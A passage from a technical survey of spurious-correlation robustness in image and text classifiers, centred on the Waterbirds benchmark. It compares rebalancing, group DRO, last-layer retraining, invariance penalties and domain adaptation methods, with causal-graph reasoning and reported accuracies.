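| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them at test time would lower average accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### The diagram and the failure

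Sagawa and colleagues did not draw a selection diagram, so the one below is an interpretation. It is the generic diagram with the bird's appearance absorbed into the arrow from the label Y to the image X, and C is the background.

```
  [S] ───► C ◄─── Y
           │      │
           └─► X ◄┘
```

We can be unusually confident in the arrow from Y to C, since the script used the label to decide how often to pick each kind of scene. The mathematical model of such benchmarks in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) also has the label cause the shortcut. S points only into C because only P(C | Y) changes between training and test, with the share of backgrounds matching the bird falling from 95% to 50%. The birds, scenes and pasting procedure come from the same sources throughout, so P(Y) and P(X | Y, C) stay essentially the same.

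By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image shows a waterbird are a product of three factors:

odds of waterbird = class factor × background factor × shape factor

- class factor = P(waterbird) / P(landbird)
- background factor = P(C | waterbird) / P(C | landbird)
- shape factor = P(X | waterbird, C) / P(X | landbird, C)

The background can outweigh the bird's shape, as with the half-hidden bird. In the training data, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, so if the classes are equally common, a water background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. For a landbird on water whose shape favours "landbird" by 5 to 1, the trained model gives "waterbird" a probability of 79%. Without the background factor, it would give "landbird" 83%.

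Waterbirds on land are much harder to classify than landbirds on water because the real classes are not equally common. In the training images with water backgrounds, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 1,057 to 184, or 5.7 to 1. In those with land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or 62 to 1. To outweigh these odds, the shape of a landbird on water must favour the right answer by more than 5.7 to 1, and the shape of a waterbird on land must favour it by more than 62 to 1.

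### What equal groups remove

Graph surgery, the method from the aspirin example, would delete P(C | Y) from the formula. Rebalancing achieves much the same by changing the data. Suppose each training image gets a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. All four groups then have the same total weight, so in the weighted data each class is half on land and half on water. The background factor is ½ divided by ½, which is 1. With enough data, a model fitted to these images approaches

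P(Y | X) ∝ P(X | Y, C)

This is the surgery predictor given earlier without its factor P(Y), which drops out because making the groups equal in size also makes the two classes equally common. Weighting each image by 1 / P(C | Y) instead would keep the class proportions and match the surgery predictor exactly. The connection with surgery is also an interpretation, because the papers that proposed these methods for Waterbirds do not derive them from a selection diagram.

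In the aspirin example, surgery gave a stable prediction that was wrong in both hospitals. On Waterbirds, its prediction is both stable and right for the test set, because the background factor is 1 there. The benchmark therefore favors rebalancing. In a collection where most waterbirds stood on land, a balanced model would be just as stable, but it would ignore the background when it would again be useful, with land now suggesting a waterbird.

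This derivation assumes enough data to estimate P(X | Y, C) in every group. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a neural network can memorise them. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this memorisation.

### Ordinary training and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After ordinary training, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every group, including the smallest, 56 waterbirds on land, but scored 60.0% on the worst test group. It had fitted those 56 images without learning a rule that worked for new ones. Once the loss is close to zero on every image, giving some images more weight has almost no effect.

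Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes a training example and raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss is high. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the network on that example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence over training.

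The worst group's loss is the highest average loss on any mixture of the four groups, so group DRO, which minimizes it, guards against any change in P(C | Y) or P(Y). It does not protect against changes in P(X | Y, C).

With standard settings, group DRO reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group, because it too could memorise the training set. Sagawa and colleagues then made memorisation harder. A strong penalty on large network weights raised the accuracy to 84.6%, and stopping after a single pass through the data raised it to 86.0%. Mao and colleagues compared their method with a group DRO result of 76.9%, so they may have beaten only the weaker version with standard settings.

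Under the same restrictions, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell to 21.3% with the penalty and 6.7% with early stopping. A network that can no longer fit every image fails to fit those that contribute least to its objective, which in ordinary training are the images from rare groups. Under the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training images.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the group DRO model with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, so that training would favour small groups more. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%. In their final comparison, which searched more settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0%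 for fixed weights that equalise the groups, and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% for ordinary training to 93.5% for group DRO. Some loss is expected because the average uses the training proportions, under which the background is a helpful cue.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether such elaborate training was necessary. They tried two simple ways to equalise the groups. Reweighting draws the training images so that each group appears equally often, which means that a given waterbird on land turns up about 62 times as often as a given landbird on land. Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. (Their table of group sizes has the two kinds of bird swapped.)

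Subsampling had the highest worst-group accuracy, 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for reweighting and 87.1% for group DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs, so subsampling did about as well as the other two methods even though it discarded 95% of the images. Training with subsampling was also about seven times faster than with group DRO across the four benchmarks.

A toy example in the same paper suggests why. The data have one core feature, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. A model trained in the ordinary way uses the spurious feature to fit the majority and the noise to memorise the minority. After subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, so the model uses the core feature. Reweighting also works, but only if training stops at the right moment, because the many majority examples are still there and a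 model trained for long enough can go back to memorising the minority.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for linear classifiers that separate the training examples by the widest possible margin. The decision boundary of such a classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group tends to contain more of them. When extreme values are common enough, the classifier trained on all the data is close to the one that uses the spurious feature, and cutting the groups to equal size reduces the worst-group error. This shows that more data can hurt even a very simple model, though how far the result applies to deep networks is less clear.

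The most surprising result from Idrissi and colleagues is that ordinary training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy, when the same kind of network scored 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, then used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose both the settings and when to stop training. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over their four benchmarks fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

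The Waterbirds validation set complicates the diagram's explanation. Its backgrounds are already independent of the label, so choosing a model on it amounts to using labelled data from the target domain. With models chosen this way, equalising the training groups added only about two to four points. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set would normally be a random part of the training data and so just as skewed, which would make choosing settings harder.

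### Last-layer retraining

In a network like ResNet-50, a final linear layer combines the features, the list of numbers computed from the image, into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left the features alone and replaced only this last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced training set.
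2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and discard that layer.
3. Take a subset of the validation images with equal numbers from all four groups, and fit a new last layer to it, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
4. Repeat the third step with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Training the new layer takes very little computation. The method has a data advantage because it trains on validation images, which most competing methods use only to choose settings. The validation set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set.

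If a new last layer is enough, the features must already have described the bird well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by evaluating networks trained on different versions of Waterbirds on test birds with a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
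| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training data for the network in the third row had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. On images with the background removed, the network still classified the birds almost as well as one trained only on such images. It had learned the core features, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

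Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. This fits the Bayes calculation, where the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. In the earlier example, the shape contributes ln 5 ≈ 1.6 towards landbird and the background contributes ln 19 ≈ 2.9 towards waterbird. A last layer fitted to balanced groups can shrink the background term and leave the shape term in place.

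Networks do not always learn the core features. The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it had useful features for recognising objects before it saw any of these birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also got good results without pretraining on simpler images, where a handwritten digit was the shortcut and a second picture below it was the core feature. But when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the second picture was a photograph of a car or truck, the new last layer could not recover the core feature well.

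Alavi found a clearer failure of last-layer retraining. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with randomised shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 19%, because the features contained too little information about the animals. Training the whole network on such images gave about 71%.

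Alavi also reran several of the standard methods on Waterbirds, using the final network from each training run. The table shows these results next to the earlier ones.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 87.6% | – | – |
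| Subsampling | – | 89.1% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% | – | 86.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | – | – | 92.9% | 92.2% |

The results for ordinary training differ by more than 20 points, while all the results below that row lie between 86% and 93%. How much rebalancing appears to help therefore depends largely on how carefully tuned the baseline is.

### When nobody has recorded the background

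Equalising the groups requires knowing which group each image belongs to. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, uses a first network's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. It trains this network briefly, then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats the training images the first one got wrong many times. The method assumes that a briefly trained network relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes should mostly be images where the shortcut fails. JTT reached 85.6% in the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, about the same as ordinary training, and 80.6% in Alavi's, 6.5 points better than ordinary training there.

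Methods for shrinking datasets rely on similar guesses. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, scored each training image by how far a trained network's prediction was from the true label. They then trained a new network on 40% of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with the hardest images, 58.2% with a random selection and 30.2% with the easiest. The easiest images did worst because they are mostly birds on matching backgrounds. A random selection that used the true group labels to balance the groups as far as possible gave the highest accuracy, 83.3%. Full balance was impossible because 40% of the data is about 1,900 images and the smallest group has only 56.

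Equal group sizes were not enough, though. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that when they kept only a few percent of the data, with the same number of images from each group, choosing the hardest images within each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random.

Treating the choice of images as a sampling node, which marks which cases enter a dataset, suggests why the method of subsampling matters. Random subsampling within groups depends only on Y and C, so it leaves P(X | Y, C) unchanged. Choosing images by difficulty also depends on X, so it distorts this distribution, which rebalancing is supposed to preserve. That can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the easiest images in each group also distorts the distribution but did less damage than choosing the hardest. The hardest images probably do extra harm because many are atypical or mislabeled.

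In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) selected images by content instead of difficulty. An auxiliary network breaks each image into many visual concepts, such as textures, colours or types of background. The method then builds a subset one image at a time, and each further example of a concept counts for less than the one before. Rare concepts therefore make up a larger share of the subset than of the full dataset. It also checks that similar images share a rare concept, so that it does not fill the subset with oddities.

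Finding rare concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.6% with 10% of Waterbirds, compared with 52.3% for a random 10%. With 30%, it reached 77.9%, close to the 80.1% that the same network achieved on all the data. The method reduces the amount of data needed, but it doesn't remove the link between background and label. Its accuracy didn't exceed 80.1% at any size, while Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% from 224 images with known groups.

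Another option is to generate the missing images. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) first sort the images of each class into clusters, using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They then adapt an image generator to produce new images of a given class and cluster. They generate as many images as the original training set contains, mostly for the rare clusters, and train a classifier on the real and generated images together. Finally, they fit a new last layer to a smaller generated set with balanced clusters. The method reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels or a balanced validation set.

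The clusters work as substitutes for the true groups because backgrounds are conspicuous. On Waterbirds, the clusters matched those groups with a purity of 93.7%. On MetaShift, a set of natural photographs, purity was 72.5% and worst-group accuracy was 79.1%. A cue that hardly affected the CLIP features would not produce its own clusters, so nothing would direct the generator to fill the right gap.

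Alavi's method edits existing images. It compares the images that a network misclassifies with those it classifies confidently, has a language model suggest what differs in their surroundings, and changes that part of the image while keeping the label. Worst-group accuracy was about 94% when the edits could use exact cut-outs and replacement scenes, and 80.0% when an image generator made the edits. The suggestions correctly identified the background, but on the test benchmarks with known backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the background from one type to the other.

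As with the stars and moons, we can't tell from the training data alone which feature will be stable. Each of these methods therefore adds an assumption: that the network learns the shortcut first, that the shortcut forms clusters, or that a language model can distinguish the surroundings from the object.

The images may also contain a second shortcut that nobody has thought of. Alavi added a watermark to the Waterbirds images, and it agreed with the label 90% of the time. When a landbird on land has the watermark typical of waterbirds, the watermark favours waterbird by 9 to 1, but the background more than cancels it by favouring landbird by 19 to 1. If training removes the background's influence, the bird's shape has to outweigh the watermark alone.

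In the experiment, training with randomised backgrounds reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and it reached 98.2% when both cues were randomised. Fixing one shortcut can therefore lower accuracy on some groups even as worst-group accuracy rises.

### When the training data contain no exceptions

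If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, two of the four groups are empty. Reweighting would divide by zero, subsampling would leave no images, and group DRO would have no loss to compute for the missing groups. The diagram leads to the same conclusion, because the training data contain no information about P(X | waterbird, land), so nothing can separate the shape factor from the background factor.

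Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured the effect with CLIP features and a new last layer trained as usual. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% when 95% of the backgrounds matched the birds and 24.5% when all of them did. They left balanced last-layer retraining out of the second test because it needs minority examples. The features may still be good enough, as they were for Kirichenko and colleagues' network, which recognised 94% of birds on grey backgrounds after training with a perfect correlation between bird and background. But the last layer has no data from which to learn how to use those features.

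Zaazou and Thomas supply that information before training the network on the task. They paste a bird onto many random scenes, compute CLIP's features for each picture and average them. Since only the backgrounds differ, averaging mostly removes their effect. They then train the network to produce this average for the bird on any background. With an ordinary last layer on top, worst-group accuracy was 92.1% when the background matched the bird type in 95% of training images, and 91.8% when it matched in all of them. A control network trained to classify the same pasted images reached only 71.4% in the 100% case, so the averaging seems to matter.

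This is consistent with the diagram, because the pasted images came from the same bird and scene collections as Waterbirds and so included the combinations that the training set lacked. Somebody also had to know that the background was the cue. The benefit still carried over to real photographs. On two pairs of similar bird species, worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the original CLIP features.

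The method needs an outline of each object, though a rough one works. Replacing exact outlines with rectangular boxes lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The method cannot handle a cue that is part of the object. In CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, which the method cannot cut out and paste into another image.

### When the object itself looks different

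Rebalancing changes how often each group occurs but not the images within each group. If a new collection contains drawings of birds instead of photographs, S also points into X, and no mixture of the four training groups resembles the new data.

Kirichenko and colleagues got results on ImageNet that fit this prediction. They fitted a new last layer to images of objects from nine broad classes, each on a random background. Accuracy improved clearly on new random backgrounds, on objects shown alone, and on objects pasted onto paintings. On ImageNet-R, where the objects themselves appear as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the improvement was small even with all 45,000 training images.

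A second experiment tested texture, which, unlike a background, can't be separated from the object. It measured how often a network classifies an image by shape when the image combines one object's shape with another's texture. A standard ImageNet network did so 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%, so for texture the features have to change as well as the last layer.

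Even on Waterbirds, the images within a group can change. The class "waterbird" combines 17 kinds of bird, from albatrosses to loons, so the 56 training images of waterbirds on land average about three per kind. Giving those images more weight doesn't show the network any new examples of each kind. This may partly explain why PDE, the method mentioned at the start, did so much worse when the mix of species in the minority group changed.

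## Which independence should a model be trained to satisfy?

Rebalancing changes the training data. Another family of methods leaves the data alone and adds a term to the training objective that grows as the model comes to depend on the cue:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × invariance penalty

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Most of these methods need the cue recorded for every training example, such as the background of each photograph, but not once the model is in use. The difficult choice is which kind of independence to require, because the wrong kind penalises a classifier that is already correct.

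### Adversaries and distances

One kind of penalty uses an adversary. The main network turns an image into a representation, and a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the cue from that representation. The main network is trained to predict the label while making the cue harder for the adversary to predict. In DANN, a widely used adversarial method, the adversary predicts which domain an image came from. An adversary that does no better than chance is only weak evidence that the cue is gone, since a stronger one might still detect it.

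The other common penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needs no second network. It takes a function that scores how similar two representations are and compares averages:

MMD² = (average similarity among images on water) + (average similarity among images on land) − 2 × (average similarity between an image on water and one on land)

If the background does not affect the representations, two images on different backgrounds are on average as similar as two on the same background, so the terms of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel and it equals zero. With a suitable similarity function, the MMD is zero only if the representations have the same distribution on both backgrounds.

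### Two kinds of independence

Either penalty can enforce either of two conditions. The marginal condition requires the output to be independent of the cue, so the model must answer "waterbird" equally often on water and on land. The conditional condition requires independence given the label. Among the waterbirds, the model must answer "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, and the same must hold among the landbirds. (The literature on fairness calls these two conditions demographic parity and equalised odds.)

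Suppose the training set has 200 photographs:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 90 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 | 90 |

A perfect classifier predicts "waterbird" for 90% of the photographs with water and 10% of those with land. It does not use the background, but it violates the marginal condition because the birds are unevenly distributed across backgrounds. A classifier that satisfies the condition must get at least 80 of the 200 photographs wrong. For example, if it predicts "waterbird" for half the photographs with each background, it mislabels at least 40 waterbirds on water and at least 40 landbirds on land. The perfect classifier passes the conditional test because it labels every bird correctly on both backgrounds.

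### Reweighting before applying the penalty

The marginal condition becomes harmless if label and cue are unrelated in the data. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, therefore combine it with reweighting. (An auxiliary label is a record of the cue that is available during training.) Each example gets the weight

u(y, c) = P(y) P(c) / P(y, c)

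In the table, the weight is 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 for birds on the matching background and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the others, so every cell has a total weight of 50. With these weights, the perfect classifier predicts "waterbird" for half the weight in each column and passes the marginal test. The method uses the weights in both the prediction loss and the MMD penalty.

Makar and colleagues argue that both parts are necessary. Without the weights, the penalty gives inaccurate models, for the reason just shown. Weighting alone would remove the shortcut given unlimited data, but in a small dataset a few heavily weighted images dominate the result. The penalty helps by ruling out many models that use the background, which leaves fewer to choose from. It can also overfit, with the MMD close to zero on the training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore discard any model whose MMD on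 held-out data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Maggie Makar, describes a way to remove shortcuts without retraining. It starts from the fact that, in an anticausal task like this one, the cue shifts a well-trained model's log-odds by a constant, which for the birds is the logarithm of the background factor in the earlier Bayes calculation. The method uses an auxiliary model to rewrite the input with each possible value of the cue, then averages the classifier's predictions. For the half-hidden bird in the earlier example, the classifier gives a 31% chance of a waterbird on land and would give 97% on water. The plain average is 64%, while the correct figure without the background is 80%. Equal weights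 therefore rank the cases correctly but give the wrong probabilities. The best weights are the chances of each background for a bird of that shape in the training data, here 26% for land and 74% for water, and they give the correct 80%. Matton and colleagues estimate such weights from the language model's own probabilities, and use equal weights if diagnostic tests suggest that the estimates are unreliable. On two text benchmarks and six models, the method often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data.

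### Reading the condition off the graph

Whether to condition on the label depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with what people usually want from a classifier, which is that changing the cue and nothing else should leave the answer unchanged. Writing X(c) for the input that would have arisen if the cue had been c, they call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

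f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for all values c and c′

A model that predicts a film's star rating from a review, for example, should not change its prediction when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant". Ordinary datasets don't contain the same review written about two different films, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of this property that they could check in such data.

A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the cue does not affect, which corresponds to the core feature F. The question is then whether F and the cue C are independent, and d-separation answers it. Here are simplified versions of the two graphs, in which an unrecorded common cause U links the label and the cue:

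```
  Anticausal: the label causes the input

  [S] ───► U ───► C ───► X
           │             ▲
           ▼             │
           Y ───► F ─────┘

  Causal: the input causes the label

  [S] ───► U ───► C ───► X
           │             ▲
           ▼             │
           Y ◄─── F ─────┘
```

The 2021 graphs had no selection node. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) includes a node for the domain that determines the distribution of U, as S does here.

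In both graphs, the path F → X ← C is closed because X is a collider. (The model takes X as input, but the penalty compares distributions of outputs without conditioning on X.) In the anticausal graph, the other path is F ← Y ← U → C. It is open unless we condition on the label Y, so F and C are independent given Y but dependent otherwise. In the causal graph, the other path is F → Y ← U → C, where Y is a collider. F and C are therefore independent without conditioning, and conditioning on Y would make them dependent.

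The result changes if the association comes from how the cases were selected. A dataset of films with at least 100 reviews might include only the excellent horror films but most of the romantic comedies, which would link genre to rating. In a causal task, the path is then F → Y → sampled ← C. Every analysis of the dataset conditions on the sampling node, a collider, which opens the path, so only conditioning on Y can close it. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) adds the case where the label influences the cue directly, as in Waterbirds.

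| Why label and cue go together | Anticausal task | Causal task |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the cue | Conditional | Conditional |
| They have a common cause | Conditional | Marginal |
| The choice of cases depended on both | Conditional | Conditional, with extra assumptions |

Only one of the six cases calls for the marginal condition. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition is valid for every graph, so a method with a fixed penalty must fail on some datasets.

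The table assumes that nothing else connects F to C. Gulls and mallards are both waterbirds, but in natural photographs a gull is more likely to have the sea behind it. A representation that described the birds accurately would therefore violate even the conditional independence. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that their penalties would discard more information than necessary.

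Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict. Suppose a feature, such as floating, is present only when the bird is a waterbird and the background is water. In every domain, any bird with this feature is a waterbird, but an invariant predictor has to ignore the feature because changing the background would remove it.

### Experiments with matched and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties with BERT, a language model from 2018, on predicting the scores of Amazon reviews. They treat this task as anticausal because people write the text to explain the score. They added an artificial cue by attaching one of two suffixes to common words such as "the". Swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty and as few as 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews.

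They then used the sentiment of real reviews as the cue, and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In the anticausal task, models predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", and the marginal penalty made them more sensitive to the swaps. The causal task was to predict whether readers had found the review helpful. There, accuracy held up best under the marginal penalty when the link between sentiment and label changed. They had created that link themselves by setting different thresholds for "helpful", so the causal case was partly artificial.

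Kaur and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories. In the two training domains, the lighting was strongly correlated with the category, and in the test domain it was unrelated. The same network was trained with four versions of the penalty:

| Requirement on the model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
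| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting within each domain | 76.2% |
| Independent of lighting within each category | 79.7% |
| Independent of lighting within each category and domain | 85.4% |

In the graph, the label influences the cue, so the independence should be conditional on the category. It should also be conditional on the domain, because each domain contained different toys. In a selection diagram, S would then point into both the toys' appearance and the lighting, leaving a path between them that only conditioning on the domain closes.

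Even the mismatched penalties beat ordinary training here, but Kaur and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, using data from the test distribution. When they increased λ, accuracy fell below 40% with the penalty that enforces independence within each domain alone, while it hardly changed with the penalty that enforces the correct condition. So someone without data from the test distribution could easily choose a harmful value of λ.

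With CACM, the user specifies how each cue is related to the label, and the method applies the matching MMD penalties. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, it reached 70.4%, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training and 29.4% for C-MMD, an existing conditional method. But CACM received the colour of each training digit, while C-MMD received only the domain, so the result is better evidence for recording the cue than for choosing the right condition.

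On Waterbirds, all the methods knew the background. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with ordinary training and 84.5% with CACM, and the existing methods gave a mixed picture:

| Type of penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 68.1% | 77.0% |
| Adversary | 78.5% | 69.9% |

The theory favours the right-hand column, which did better for MMD but worse for the adversarial methods. CACM and the conditional MMD method nominally impose the same condition, yet their results differ by 7.5 points. On this benchmark, implementation details mattered about as much as the condition itself. CACM's 84.5% is slightly below the 86% to 93% that most rebalancing methods reached in other papers.

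### Independence is weaker than invariance

A model can satisfy the right condition and still react to the cue. Suppose an irrelevant detail of each image acts like a fair coin toss. On heads, the model answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, and on tails it does the reverse. Half of its answers are "waterbird" on each background, so its output is independent of the background. Yet changing the background of any image would change the model's answer.

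Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, in general, no set of independence conditions limits how often a model's answer would change with the cue. They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if the cue influences none of the variables it uses. If the cue influences every variable, the only invariant predictor gives everyone the same answer.

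The objection is decisive against anyone who wants a guarantee about individual cases. It matters much less for accuracy in a new domain. If only P(C | Y) changes, the distribution of outputs for each label in the new domain is

P*(f | Y) = Σ_c P(f | Y, c) P*(c | Y)

Conditional independence makes P(f | Y, c) the same for every c, so the sum is P(f | Y), whatever the new backgrounds are. Each class's error rate therefore stays the same, even for the coin-tossing model, whose accuracy is 50% everywhere. Stable accuracy requires that the condition really holds and that the images within each group don't change, but it doesn't require counterfactual invariance.

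### Why aligning whole domains can fail

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a model is trained on labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from a target domain. DANN and similar methods train the representations of the two domains to be indistinguishable. This is the marginal condition with the domain in place of the cue, and it is reasonable if the domains contain the same mixture of objects and differ only in style.

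In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tried such methods on a version of Waterbirds where the mixture of groups differs greatly between source and target. The source contained the three larger training groups, and the target contained only waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabelled images for training.

| Method | Accuracy on waterbirds on land |
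|---|---|
| Source only, no adaptation | 48.4% |
| DANN (adversary) | 35.8% |
| CDAN (adversary that also uses the predictions) | 46.2% |
| MK-MMD | 45.1% |
| CORAL (matches covariances) | 50.9% |
| MCD | 59.0% |

Good alignment is harmful here because of the group sizes. Waterbirds make up 1,057 of the 4,739 source images, or 22%. If the source and target representations had exactly the same distribution, a classifier that labeled every source image correctly would label only 22% of the target images as waterbirds, although all of them are. Alignment has to match most of the target's waterbirds with source landbirds, which is easy because the waterbirds are pictured against land. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to methods that align backgrounds instead of birds.

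The same adversarial method, DANN, helped when each class was about as common in one domain as in the other. With 100 unlabelled images per digit, it raised accuracy from 63.4% to 82.0% in moving from one collection of handwritten digits to another. DANN also did well on Waterbirds in the tests by Kaur and colleagues, but that task was easier too, because the training data included labelled examples from all four groups.

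Kim and colleagues' own method fits several classifiers to random parts of the source, then trains a final model to do well under the worst mixture of their predictions for the target images. It does not align the domains. It reached 87.3% when a few labelled target images were used to choose its settings, and 83.3% without them.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires several training domains but no record of the cue. It aims to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. The corresponding condition is that the label is independent of the domain given the representation, which is the test for direct transfer applied to learned features.

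In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better in one source than in the other, so the probability of the label given colour differs between them. The digit's shape is equally reliable in both. IRM should therefore prefer shape, even though colour is more accurate. But if colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both sources, it would look as stable as shape.

IRM also assumes that the core features predict the label the same way in every domain. Wang and Veitch show that whether this holds depends on the graph. In the causal graph above, the common cause U affects the label directly, so P(Y | F) changes with the domain and only P(F) is stable. In the anticausal graph, P(F | Y) is stable, and by Bayes' rule P(Y | F) is stable only if P(Y) is also stable.

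The choice of domains can also break the assumption. Kaur and colleagues used the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset as IRM's domains. Waterbirds are common on water and rare on land, so the probability that a half-hidden bird is a waterbird differs between the domains, even if the model sees only the bird. This may explain why IRM scored 61.2% on the dataset, below ordinary training.

Two theoretical papers found deeper problems with IRM. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that even a linear IRM model can keep using unstable features if it is trained on too few domains. They also constructed non-linear models that nearly satisfy IRM's objective in training but behave like ordinarily trained models when the test data are different enough. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariance on very simple problems. That version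 checks only whether multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would reduce the loss in some domain, a much weaker test than whether a different classifier would do better.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when any method could separate stable from unstable features. In their linear model, it is sufficient for the domains to differ in every unstable direction, which requires at least one more domain than there are unstable directions. The number of examples needed per domain grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the unstable features' behaviour differs between domains, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. If the domains don't differ at all, no method can separate the features, however much data it has.

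Finding the stable feature may be impractical even with sufficient data. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets where exhaustive search would find it, but where any efficient algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem they assume to be computationally hard. This worst-case result depends on that assumption. In simulations with 20 features, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

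Zhou and colleagues also compared IRM with ordinary training on Waterbirds. When all the training domains shared a strong link between background and label, worst-group accuracy was 68% for ordinary training and 74% for IRM. When the shared link was removed, the figures were 84% and 86%. They present this as evidence that diverse domains help, but removing the link also weakened the shortcut, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. Either way, changing the data helped far more than switching to IRM.

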